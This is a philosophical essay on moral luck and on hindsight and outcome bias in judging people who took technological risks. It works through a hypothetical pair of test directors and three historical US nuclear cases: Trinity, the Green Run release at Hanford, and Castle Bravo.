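# Moral luck and hindsight in judging people who took technological risks

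## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Philosophers speak of moral luck when it is correct to judge a person partly for something outside that person's control. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase in 1976 and expected it to sound like a contradiction, since a tradition going back to Kant treats morality as the one area of life where luck does not count. *Moral Luck* (Thomas Nagel, 1979), the best-known treatment, began as a reply to Williams. Philosophers still disagree about whether moral luck exists. The disagreement matters in practice to people who test weapons, reactors and other dangerous technologies, because they have to act before they know the outcome, and the people who judge them afterwards usually know it.

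### Two test directors

Imagine two directors, each in charge of testing a new explosive device some distance from a small town. They have the same measurements and the same expert advice. Both clear the area, post guards and wait for a steady wind. Both conclude that there is still a 1% chance of an accident that would seriously injure fifty townspeople, accept that risk and go ahead. The wind holds at one site and nobody is hurt, but at the other it turns an hour after the firing and fifty people fall seriously ill.

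Do the lucky director and the unlucky director deserve different judgments? Both knew, intended and did the same things. If a hundred directors ran this test at a hundred sites, on average one would injure people, and the weather would determine which one.

An ex ante judgment of the directors is based on what they knew or could have known before the event, while an ex post judgment is made knowing how it turned out. The two directors' cases are the same ex ante but differ ex post, because one had a successful test and the other a disaster. Nagel thought that people make both kinds of judgment and mean both seriously. They can assess a risky choice in advance, but they also make another assessment that has to wait, because the outcome settles what the person has done.

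"Risk" can mean the probability of an unwanted event (here 1%) or its expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the severity (here 0.01 × 50, or half an injured person). The directors are equal on both measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that probabilities are known for certain almost only in textbook cases such as fair dice, and that nearly all real decisions rest on estimates that may be wrong. A real test can therefore have several candidate probabilities: the one the director believed, the one the measurements supported, and the one a reasonable amount of further checking would have turned up. A director who believes 1% when the available data point to 10% looks careful if judged by the first but careless if judged by the second. The example is an idealisation because it sets all three at 1%.

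### Control, and four kinds of luck

The case for judging the directors alike rests on what philosophers call the Control Principle, that we may morally judge people only to the extent that what we judge them for was in their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) adds a corollary, that two people should not receive different moral assessments if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control. The wind was beyond the directors' control. The principle is hard to reject in simple cases. If a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, you no longer want to blame her.

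Ordinary practice does not follow this principle, though. Nagel's example is a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. He will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and the brakes fail, but only for a small lapse if no child appears. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs out. Nagel suspected that the problem has no solution, and he did not conclude that either the principle or the practice is wrong.

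Part of his reason was that luck enters in more places than the result. He distinguished four:

- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out. The wind that separates the two directors is resultant luck.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices that a person faces. Nagel's example is a man who might have become an officer in a concentration camp, had he not left Germany for business reasons in 1930. Somebody with exactly the directors' character, born sixty years later, may never have a town downwind of anything.
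- Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, including temperament and capacities. A naturally anxious director might have called the test off.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. This is more or less the old problem of free will, and some philosophers think that constitutive and circumstantial luck already cover it.

Resultant and circumstantial luck matter most for judging people who took technological risks. Resultant luck determines whether a disaster happens. Circumstantial luck includes the period in which a person works, and therefore the rules and attitudes that colleagues and officials took for granted at the time. Constitutive and causal luck are just as real, but they affect every act by everyone, including the judge, so they give a committee little help in distinguishing one test director from another. Applied consistently, they could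 leave nobody responsible for anything, which is a reason to worry about blame in general.

### Wrongness, blame and what is owed

"Should we condemn the unlucky director?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the act was wrong. Wrongness is a fault in the act, and *What Is an Excuse?* (Kelly, 2012) argues that it depends on whether one could justify the act to the people it affects. Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, and both directors did this. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so both were reckless if they could not justify to the town a 1% chance of serious injury. They would have been negligent instead if they had overlooked a danger that reasonable care would have revealed. Neither definition requires that anyone gets hurt.

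Another question is whether the director is to blame. A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame for the act, and an excuse is a fact that removes or lessens blame without making the act right. Some philosophers, including P. F. Strawson, have held that an excuse shows the person acted without ill will or disregard. Kelly replies that this makes excused wrongdoing merely apparent, when in many cases the wrong is real. For example, a soldier who shoots a civilian on a superior's orders has acted wrongly and intentionally, yet may deserve less than full blame. Excuses also come in degrees. Most people blame a thief less if the money was for a sick child's treatment than if it was for video games.

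Ignorance is the most common excuse in cases involving new technology. Factual ignorance means not knowing what an act will or may do. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, note that there is little disagreement that it excuses people who are not at fault for being ignorant. For example, nobody should blame you for putting arsenic in the tea if you had no idea it was in the sugar. But ignorance can be culpable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission by which people make or keep themselves ignorant, such as throwing away a safety manual unread. A director who cancels a fallout survey because the results might be awkward has performed a benighting act, and on most views he cannot then plead ignorance.

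Moral ignorance, not knowing that an act is wrong, is far more contested as an excuse. It can result from a factual mistake or occur without one, and the two cases are easy to confuse. A director who thinks the land downwind is empty may conclude that the test is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* classes such ignorance as "impure", because the moral mistake follows from a factual one. A director who knows that people live there, but thinks it is fine to expose them without telling them, is ignorant in a purely moral way, since he has all the relevant facts.

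Another question is what the director, or the organisation behind the test, owes the people harmed. This question can arise even when no one is at fault. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels something a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret. It may include a wish to make amends. American tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, also treats a careless person who causes harm differently from an equally careless person who causes none.

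Whether the lucky director owes anything is open to argument. Some philosophers hold what *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) calls the Harm View, the claim that risk is itself harmful even when no injury follows. Others have proposed that people have a right against risk imposition and that every infringement of it creates a duty to compensate. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with that proposal, understandably, since nearly everything anyone does puts somebody at some risk.

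The unlucky director's test injured fifty people, but whether it was wrong and whether the director is to blame depend on the background. If the test was the only way to find out whether identical devices stored beside a city were about to explode, going ahead was plausibly right and the director is not to blame, but the fifty still have a strong claim to treatment and compensation. In a second case, the test had no purpose that could justify a 1% risk, but a superior had given the director convincing false figures that put the risk at one in a million. Many would say the test was wrong, though philosophers disagree about whether blameless ignorance changes what a person ought to do. The director has a good excuse, so the blame moves to the superior, and the injured need the same help as before. If the director instead knew that the test was pointless and went ahead anyway, the director acted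 wrongly and is fully to blame, and the fifty should still be compensated.

A person can even be blameworthy without having acted wrongly. On one view, acting against their own belief about what is right makes people blameworthy. A director who goes ahead with the test while convinced that it will kill people unjustifiably would then be to blame even if the device was harmless all along.

### Two ways in which knowing the outcome can mislead

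In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) define hindsight bias as thinking that an event was easier to predict than it was, once one knows that it happened. They distinguish three levels: people misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), see the event as inevitable ("it had to happen"), or credit themselves with foresight ("I knew it would happen"). Hindsight bias differs from learning from experience, since everyone planning another test after the accident should take the shifting wind into account. The error is to judge the director's earlier decision by that knowledge and fault the director for not having had it.

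Outcome bias, by contrast, is rating the quality of a decision by its result even when the risk and the information are held fixed. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, distinguished two ways an outcome can affect a verdict. It can raise the judge's estimate of how probable the harm was, which makes the decision look worse, or, in outcome bias, it can change the verdict directly without changing the estimate. Doctors who supervise trainees seem to be prone to outcome bias, since *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports that they gave the same diagnostic decision lower scores when the last sentence of the case described a bad result.

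Suppose a panel reviews the unlucky director's test. One member decides that the chance of an accident must have been about 20%, and blames the director for accepting that risk. This is hindsight bias, because the same member would have said 1% if shown the lucky director's file, which contains the same data. Kneer and Skoczeń observe in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* that the rest of such reasoning may be sound, since accepting a 20% risk really would be worse than accepting a 1% risk. A second member shows outcome bias by agreeing that the risk was 1% but still rating the decision to run the test as poor, after rating the lucky director's identical decision as sound. Showing this member the original calculation would not help, because the member already accepts the 1% figure.

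Both biases are easy to spot in the pair because the example specifies what the directors knew, so the outcome can't reveal anything more about their knowledge. With real people, an accident is sometimes fair evidence that someone knew of a danger or neglected it.

Hindsight bias is a mistake on any theory of blame, even one that lets outcomes count, because blame under such a theory still depends on the true probability. Baron and Hershey's work on outcome bias concerned judgments of the quality of a decision, and they allowed that there can be good reasons to punish people more when the consequences are worse. So someone who says "both decisions were equally good, but the unlucky director is more to blame" has not shown outcome bias in their sense. That person has taken a side on whether resultant luck is real, and needs to support it with an argument.

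### Three answers

The first answer is to judge both directors by the knowable risk, which gives them the same verdict. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman, David Enoch and Matthew Talbert have each defended some version of this. The opposing answer, which Michael Moore defends, is to let the outcome count, so that the unlucky director can be more to blame than the lucky one. How much more may depend on whether there was any fault to begin with. Nagel's driver, for example, will feel terrible about the child, but if his brakes were in order, he has nothing to reproach himself for.

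Another answer is to judge by the standards of the time, meaning the moral, professional and official rules that people accepted when they acted. This gives no reason to judge the two directors differently if they worked in the same year under the same rules. It matters when someone compares either of them with a director who runs the same test decades later, after the rules on warning and consent have changed. Because it addresses circumstantial luck but not resultant luck, a person can combine it with either of the other answers. For instance, they might hold that the directors are equally to blame and that neither is to blame for much.

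## Three nuclear cases: what was known beforehand and what followed

The two imaginary directors both knew that the risk was 1%. Nobody who ran a real nuclear test had such a reliable figure, so judging them starts with working out what they knew. Three American cases are useful because the people in charge had such different luck. At Trinity in 1945, the worst thing anybody feared turned out to be physically impossible. At Hanford in 1949, bad weather disrupted a deliberate release of radioactive iodine, but the harm was too small to detect. At Bikini in 1954, a miscalculated bomb went off in an unfavorable wind, and people downwind fell ill.

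### Trinity, July 1945

In the summer of 1942 a handful of physicists met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer to study whether an atomic bomb could set off a much larger fusion explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb's heat would do to the air. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the fear that a single secret test might start fusion in the surrounding air or water that would spread until it enveloped the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago.

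Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically, but two that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring nuclei enough to make them fuse too, the reaction would sustain itself.

Hot air also loses energy, however. At these temperatures atoms come apart into bare nuclei and loose electrons. The electrons swerve as they pass the nuclei, and each swerve gives off radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. At any temperature T, then, what matters is the ratio

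S(T) = (rate of energy loss by radiation) ÷ (rate of energy release by fusion)

If S stays above 1 at every temperature, hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and any reaction dies out.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made this comparison in a Los Alamos report, using assumptions that made disaster seem more likely. They assumed that practically every collision energetic enough to overcome the repulsion led to fusion, and that each fusion released 17.7 million electron volts (MeV, a unit for the energy of single particles), although some of the likely reactions release less. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 essay that goes through the report step by step, adds that later measurements put the likelihood of fusion at most at about half what they assumed. Even with the report's assumptions, S never fell below about 1.6, and it came that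 low only when the nuclei had energies of around 10 MeV, which corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. At lower energies the losses were thousands of times larger than the gains.

To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would first have to get the air that hot throughout a ball about 57 metres in radius, so the planet was safer than a margin of 1.6 suggests. Fast helium nuclei from the fusion reactions travel roughly that far before giving up their energy, so they would carry the heat out of anything smaller. The 2026 essay estimates that the Trinity bomb fell short of heating such a ball by a factor of about a hundred million.

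Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave the public a different argument. Bethe (1946) explained that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about twenty million degrees, and even there comparable reactions take millions of years.

The report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test. It ends on a less confident note, with a call for further work, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes this as though the project had the report before the test and went ahead regardless, and concludes that those in charge did not know ignition was impossible. He has the order of events wrong, but correcting it does little to defend the project,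 because if the three still wanted better experiments in August 1946, they can hardly have had them in July 1945. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations. But he was arguing that the hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to play up the contrast.

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Bethe that gives an insider's account of what was known before the Trinity test in July 1945. Soon after Teller raised the possibility that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, Bethe studied it and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer quickly accepted this, and Konopinski did a much more thorough calculation at Los Alamos. He and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943 but never published it. Bethe said his only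 worry on the day was that a component he had helped design would fail. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was watching, and when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had ignited.

The physicists who had done the calculations seem to have been confident, though the evidence is largely recollection. Bethe's wording became more definite over the years. Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", and by the 1970s he was calling it impossible.

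Ord points out that secrecy ruled out external review, and that the people checking the calculation wanted their country to have the bomb, which made them vulnerable to motivated thinking. An outsider, the Nobel laureate physicist Percy Bridgman, did object before the next tests. He wrote to Bethe in March 1946 that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and his main fear was a public backlash against science.

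### Compton's "three in a million"

Accounts of Trinity often repeat that Compton would accept up to a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 feature in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had talked to him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation proved it "slightly less".

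In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to argue that the danger was real. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. The number has also changed in retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller.

Bethe's explanation was that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying. The 2026 essay suggests treating Compton's story as apocryphal, partly because the true probability was zero. That seems a weak reason, since a person can set a limit for a risk that later turns out not to exist. A better reason for doubt is that the number rests on one second-hand report, printed fourteen years after the test. Another is that the 1946 calculation, the fullest one available, contains only rates of energy gain and loss,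 not a probability. Compton may have had some such limit in mind, but the evidence doesn't support quoting three in a million as the odds that the project calculated and accepted.

### Fallout from Trinity

The real danger was fallout. In the months before the test, two Los Alamos physicists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that radioactive dust could fall on people living downwind. The test team sent radiation monitors into the surrounding country, kept army trucks ready for an evacuation, and delayed the test by an hour and a half because of a thunderstorm. They did not warn the residents, since the test was secret, and they evacuated nobody.

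*A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) puts the bomb's yield at 24.8 kilotons, above the older official figure of 21. The explosion dropped fallout on ranches and villages in New Mexico. Reines later reviewed the evidence on contamination in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, to help decide whether further tests were feasible without endangering American lives and property. A study of the cancer risk for the US National Cancer Institute was not published until 2020. It suggested perhaps several hundred extra cancers, mostly of the thyroid, with wide uncertainty.

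### The Green Run, December 1949

In September 1949 American instruments picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. The US Air Force then wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases, which aircraft might be able to detect. But on trial flights around Hanford, the American plutonium factory in Washington State, instruments detected nothing beyond two miles because the plant had cut its emissions so much. According to the *ACHRE Report*, published in 1995 by the US government's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and General Electric, which ran Hanford, agreed on 25 October 1949 to create a plume big enough to track.

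Hanford produced plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel and then dissolving it. Dissolving the fuel released iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its activity every eight days. Operators normally let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days first, but for the Green Run they waited 16 days ("green" meant insufficiently cooled). A quarter of the iodine is left after 16 days but less than a two-thousandth after 90, so the shorter wait alone left about 600 times as much iodine in the fuel. They also did not run the scrubbers, which usually removed an estimated 90% of the iodine from the exhaust.

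Hanford released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 through the stack in the early hours of 3 December. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) This was almost certainly the site's largest single-day release, but it was only about 1% of what the site released between 1945 and 1947, when making bombs quickly took priority.

By 1949 the rules had tightened. An AEC safety panel had concluded that wartime levels of risk were no longer appropriate, and the chair of the AEC's working group on stack gases wrote that "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present". Daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. In practice, the operating limits required long cooling, scrubbing, and releases only in suitable weather, and set a "permissible permanent concentration" on vegetation to prevent injury to livestock. The planners of the Green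 Run deliberately gave up the long cooling and the scrubbing but intended to wait for suitable weather.

The planners wanted a temperature inversion to hold the plume aloft, no rain or low cloud, a light to moderate wind from the west or south-west, and strong dilution before the plume reached the ground. They chose these conditions to help the aircraft, though the conditions resembled those that normally protected people living nearby. On the evening of 2 December, the weather was not what the planners had expected. Jack Healy, a member of Hanford's radiation safety staff, decided to go ahead anyway, and later recalled no pressure from the Air Force to do so. The plume then hung over the area for several days. Radioactivity reached 400 times the permissible concentration on vegetation and about 80 times the limit in animal thyroids. These multiples make the danger look greater than it was,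 because the limits were for permanent contamination and this iodine was mostly gone within weeks.

Nobody seems to have objected beforehand. The Advisory Committee's *An Analysis of the Green Run* (1994), a draft memo by its staff, found no indication that anyone in government had reviewed the plan except the people promoting it. Afterwards, Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" in his monthly report, but added that the safety staff would resist a repeat because the radioactivity had come close to significant levels and had not spread as forecast.

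Parker also did not know about the main danger. In 1949 nobody knew that people, especially children, get most of their radioactive iodine from the milk of cows that have grazed on contaminated pasture. Healy said decades later that Parker would have objected strongly had he known. The planners could not have allowed for this exposure, and the committee called it "fortunate" that the risks were no higher.

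Its estimate of the damage was 0.04 expected fatal cancers among 30,000 people, or about one chance in 25 that the release killed anybody. This estimate is rough, since the staff memo put the exposed population at roughly 100,000. The memo put the highest individual dose at 188 millirem to the thyroid. The Advisory Committee concluded that in retrospect the health risk had been negligible compared with other exposures at Hanford.

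According to the Advisory Committee, the neighbours learned of the release only in 1986, when the Department of Energy answered activists' requests with 19,000 pages of documents. Nobody had told them to stay indoors that week or to change what they ate. Some of them do not believe the reassuring figures. Tom Bailie, who grew up on a farm nearby, told the committee of a "death mile" where every family that drank the water and milk had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer. His testimony concerns Hanford's total emissions, which were far larger than this release, so it cannot show what the release did. The committee accepted, however, that after so much secrecy even a flawless federal study would probably not convince him.

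It is also unclear what the exercise achieved. The aircraft followed the gases for more than 100 miles. Yet the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence never mention the Green Run, and a 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium plants drew on Hanford's routine surveys instead.

### Castle Bravo, March 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb named Shrimp at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Atomic Archive's *The BRAVO Test* gives 5 megatons. The actual yield was about 15 megatons, roughly 600 times that of the Trinity test.

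The usual explanation is that the designers made a mistake about lithium. Shrimp's fuel was a solid compound of deuterium and lithium, which has two stable forms. When the lighter form, lithium-6, absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium. The designers were counting on this reaction because tritium fuses readily with deuterium. They assumed that the other form, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. But the fusion of tritium with deuterium releases neutrons of about 14 MeV, which are fast enough to break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The lithium-7 therefore produced additional tritium, which led to more fusion. By Ord's account, it contributed more energy than the lithium-6 did.

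The planners had thought about fallout. Nobody was living on Bikini, and they had declared a danger area to keep ships away. But their method of forecasting fallout was poor. The only long-range data on fallout from a burst at ground level came from one small shot in 1951, and they could not reliably predict what the upper part of a very tall cloud would do. They used the method to supplement their other information and did not base any decisions on it.

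The task force commanders went ahead with the shot although the winds had become less favourable in the hours before it. The lower winds were blowing north-east or east, and the inhabited atoll of Rongelap lay to the east. Higher up, winds across 35% of the cloud's expected height were blowing west, away from Rongelap. The forecasters had no data for the top 30%. Before the hydrogen bomb test of 1952, most of the known winds up to 90,000 feet had been blowing west.

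Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached 236 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen at a weather station on Rongerik Atoll, and the 23 crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat that was outside the danger area. On Rongelap, white ash fell for hours. People there suffered burns and lost hair, and the navy did not evacuate them until about two days after the explosion. Many of them later developed thyroid tumours. The *Lucky Dragon*'s radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors attributed his death to radiation, but American officials disputed this. The outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

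### Could the planners of Bravo have known better?

*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) provides the best evidence that the designers of Castle Bravo could have foreseen how lithium-7 would behave. By July 1954, four months after the explosion, Los Alamos had estimated the likelihood that 14-MeV neutrons would produce tritium from lithium-7 at 325 ± 75 millibarns. The modern value is 302. Los Alamos relied mainly on measurements that already existed, so most of what the designers needed was available before the test.

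Even a careful team might have missed it. The July estimate came after a lithium-fuelled bomb had gone badly wrong, so it was clear what to look up. In February the same quantity was one of a great many in the calculation, and judging the designers by the July figure risks hindsight bias. But even an uncertain estimate would have been good enough, since the bottom of the July range is 250 and the designers had in effect used zero. They could have avoided the error with the knowledge of 1954, but how negligent they were depends on what they checked and why they felt able to leave lithium-7 out.

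The 1952 test may have given an earlier warning. According to *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from the time, the bomb released more than five times the energy its makers predicted. If that is right, they had good reason afterwards to plan for a large overshoot. But outsiders had poor access to such figures in 1954, so this one deserves little weight.

Ord uses Bravo to cast doubt on Trinity. The scientists had spent longer on the Bravo calculation and understood fusion better by then, yet they made a major error, so he doubts that the ignition calculation deserved the trust it got. This is a fair point about the reliability of secret calculations by a small group, but it gives less reason to worry about ignition itself. An error of Bravo's size, a factor of two or three, could have eliminated the margin of 1.6 if the assumptions behind it had been realistic, but they were deliberately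 pessimistic. The bomb also fell short of heating enough air by a factor of a hundred million, and an error of that size would have made no real difference to this shortfall.

The decision about the winds is harder to blame on ignorance. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the contamination to the miscalculated yield, but a 6-megaton bomb in the same winds would also have sent fallout east, though less of it. The commanders knew which way the lower winds were blowing and that they had no data for the top of the cloud. Even without better physics, they could have waited for another day or moved the people of Rongelap beforehand, as the navy had done for the 1946 tests. In their favour, they expected less than half the yield, and so a lower cloud, and they had very little experience of what a bomb this size would do when fired at ground level. Their forecast is therefore understandable, but it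 is less clear why they relied on it with people living downwind.

| | Trinity, 1945 | Green Run, 1949 | Castle Bravo, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risk | Ignition of the atmosphere, which the project's physicists had calculated to be extremely unlikely; fallout on people downwind | Iodine contamination well above routine levels; nobody yet knew about exposure through milk | Fallout from a bomb of about 6 megatons, with some winds blowing towards inhabited atolls and no data for the highest ones |
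| Precautions | Repeated calculations, with no outside review; monitors, trucks for evacuation, a delay for weather; no warning to residents | Weather conditions set in advance but not met on the night; scrubbers off; no warning to residents | Danger area for ships; weather briefings; no evacuation of Rongelap beforehand |
| Outcome | No ignition, which was physically impossible; fallout that may have caused several hundred cancers | 8,000 curies released; 0.04 expected deaths; lasting distrust once the secret came out | 15 megatons; 236 islanders, 28 servicemen and 23 fishermen exposed, many of whom fell ill |
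| Still disputed | How much doubt remained in July 1945; whether Compton ever set a limit of three in a million; the number of cancers | Whether the test was worth doing; whether residents' illnesses have anything to do with Hanford | Whether careful designers would have caught the lithium-7 error; whether the commanders should have waited; what killed Kuboyama |

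## The view that only the risk as it could be known counts

One way to judge the people behind these three tests is to ignore the results. Kant wrote that a good will that achieved nothing despite its greatest efforts would still "shine by itself" like a jewel, and that success or failure could not change its worth. Philosophers usually read this as a denial that results can change how much praise or blame a person deserves. Hartman argues in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck* that the passage does not support that reading and that Kant allowed people to be responsible for some consequences that depend on luck. He may well be right about the passage, since the worth of a will is not obviously the same as the blame someone deserves for an act.

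Adam Smith can more safely be cited as a precursor of the view. In *The theory of moral sentiments* (1759), he divided an action into the intention, the bodily movement and the consequences, and held that only the intention can be the basis of praise or blame. He wrote that consequences are under "the empire of fortune". Smith also admitted that people do not feel this way. They admire good plans less when they fail, and are less indignant about bad plans that fail.

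In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford applied the idea to risk. He imagined a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an unsound ship and sends it to sea, where the people aboard die. He then changed the story so that the ship is sound and makes this voyage and many others safely. Clifford thought the owner was just as guilty in this version, and said he would "only have been not found out".

### The argument from control

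The two imaginary test directors allow a more careful statement of the argument:

1. We may judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for was in their control. (This is the Control Principle.)
2. So if two people differ only in ways that neither of them controlled, they deserve the same moral judgment.
3. The two directors differ only in what the wind did and in the injuries that followed, and neither director controlled the wind.
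4. So they deserve the same moral judgment.
5. A judgment that would be the same whichever way the wind blew must rest on what the directors have in common, which is the risk they took and what they knew or could have known about it.
6. So we should judge both directors ex ante.

Anyone who wants to blame the unlucky director more has to either reject the Control Principle or argue that the director controlled the injuries in some looser sense.

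David Enoch argues that there is nothing odd about judging people in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a basketball coach who must decide which player takes the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chose rationally depends on the probabilities available to her, and a miss does not make the choice worse. Enoch thinks we have reason to want moral judgments of this kind too, because how well people acted in the circumstances they faced predicts their future conduct better than one result does. That seems right for a committee deciding who should direct the next test, since a director who accepted a 1% risk without suffering any consequences will probably accept it again. But blaming people involves more than predicting their conduct, and somebody could agree about the coach and still hold that moral judgments, unlike judgments of tactics, should take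 into account what a person did to others.

### Being responsible for more, and being more responsible

Michael Zimmerman accepts that the unlucky director is responsible for fifty illnesses and the lucky one for none. He distinguishes the scope of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) from its degree (how much praise or blame the person deserves). On his view, luck in results can widen the scope but cannot raise the degree. *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility* (Rolffs, 2023) illustrates this with two assassins who take equally careful aim. One kills her target, while a bird flies into the path of the other's bullet. The first is responsible for a death and the second is not, but on Zimmerman's account they are equally to blame.

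If the winds at Bikini had shifted after the last weather briefing and carried the fallout from Castle Bravo north over empty ocean, the commanders would have made the same decision on the same information. The list of what they are responsible for, which includes the exposure of everyone the fallout reached, would have been much shorter, but they would have deserved just as much blame. Zimmerman's distinction also makes it less important whether radiation killed Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator of the *Lucky Dragon*, which has long been disputed. His death may belong on the list if radiation killed him, and doesn't if something else did, but the commanders are equally to blame either way.

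Zimmerman wrote that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing". The philosopher Andrew Khoury asks why, in that case, anyone should bother with scope. He concludes that people are responsible only for their "willings", the mental part of what they do. Rolffs objects that nobody would then be responsible for killing anyone, or even for moving a finger, which would make nearly all ordinary talk of responsibility false. He also objects that Zimmerman has no way to say that one person is more responsible than another for the same outcome. We need to be able to say this about a test that employs thousands of people, because the officer who ordered the firing is more responsible for the burns on Rongelap than the electrician who wired the firing circuit. Rolffs therefore proposes two kinds of responsibility, each with its own scope and degree. Internal responsibility is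 for willings and does not depend on luck in results, but luck has a large effect on external responsibility, which is for acts and outcomes.

### Talbert's argument from what blame is

Arguments from control tend to turn into disputes about what people really control. Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, avoids this by starting from the nature of blame. He argues that to be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of resentment, and that resentment is fitting only in response to a moral affront, roughly a failure to show other people the regard they are due. Motives and intentions can be affronts, but neither a bad outcome nor the fact that someone caused it is an affront in itself. Even when people foresaw the harm they caused, we don't resent them if we accept that their reasons justified the act. A bad outcome can make disregard more noticeable, but it doesn't make it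 worse.

Talbert discusses a case from Carolina Sartorio. A man sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save the child, and decides not to. Unknown to the man, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. Sartorio holds that the presence of the sharks relieves him of responsibility for the death and makes him less blameworthy. Talbert agrees that the man isn't responsible for the death, but sees no reason to blame him less, because the sharks had nothing to do with why he didn't try to save the child.

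Sara Bernstein offers another pair of cases, in which two assassins shoot a victim at the same time. In one, either bullet alone would have killed him, and in the other it took both. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin seems to contribute more when one bullet was enough. If causing the death means that it would not have happened without the shot, each contributes more when both bullets were necessary. Someone who ties blame to causal contribution would have to choose a theory of causation before deciding which pair deserves more blame. Talbert finds this implausible, because we may already know everything about what the assassins wanted and intended.

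Castle Bravo is a similar case. The designers underestimated the bomb's yield, and the commanders fired it in unfavourable winds. On Talbert's account, what each group deserves depends on how much weight it gave to the safety of the people on Rongelap, not on which error did more of the damage.

Talbert's argument depends on his account of blame, which fits malice and indifference better than honest mistakes. A designer may have cared about the islanders but overlooked lithium-7. Talbert could treat carelessness as a form of disregard, but then the verdict depends on how carelessly the designers worked, and the size of the explosion alone cannot show that. A critic could also reject his starting point and say that people may resent an injury itself, as well as the attitude behind it.

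### Luck in choices and character

If luck in results cannot affect blame, it is hard to see why any other luck should. The commanders of Bravo did not control the history that produced hydrogen bombs, and nobody chooses to be born with a cautious temperament. Nagel thought that if we keep subtracting what people do not control, the area left for moral judgment shrinks "to an extensionless point". Hartman argues that accepting some kinds of moral luck and rejecting others is unstable. If moral fairness excludes luck in results, it must also exclude luck in circumstances and character, and then nobody is responsible for anything.

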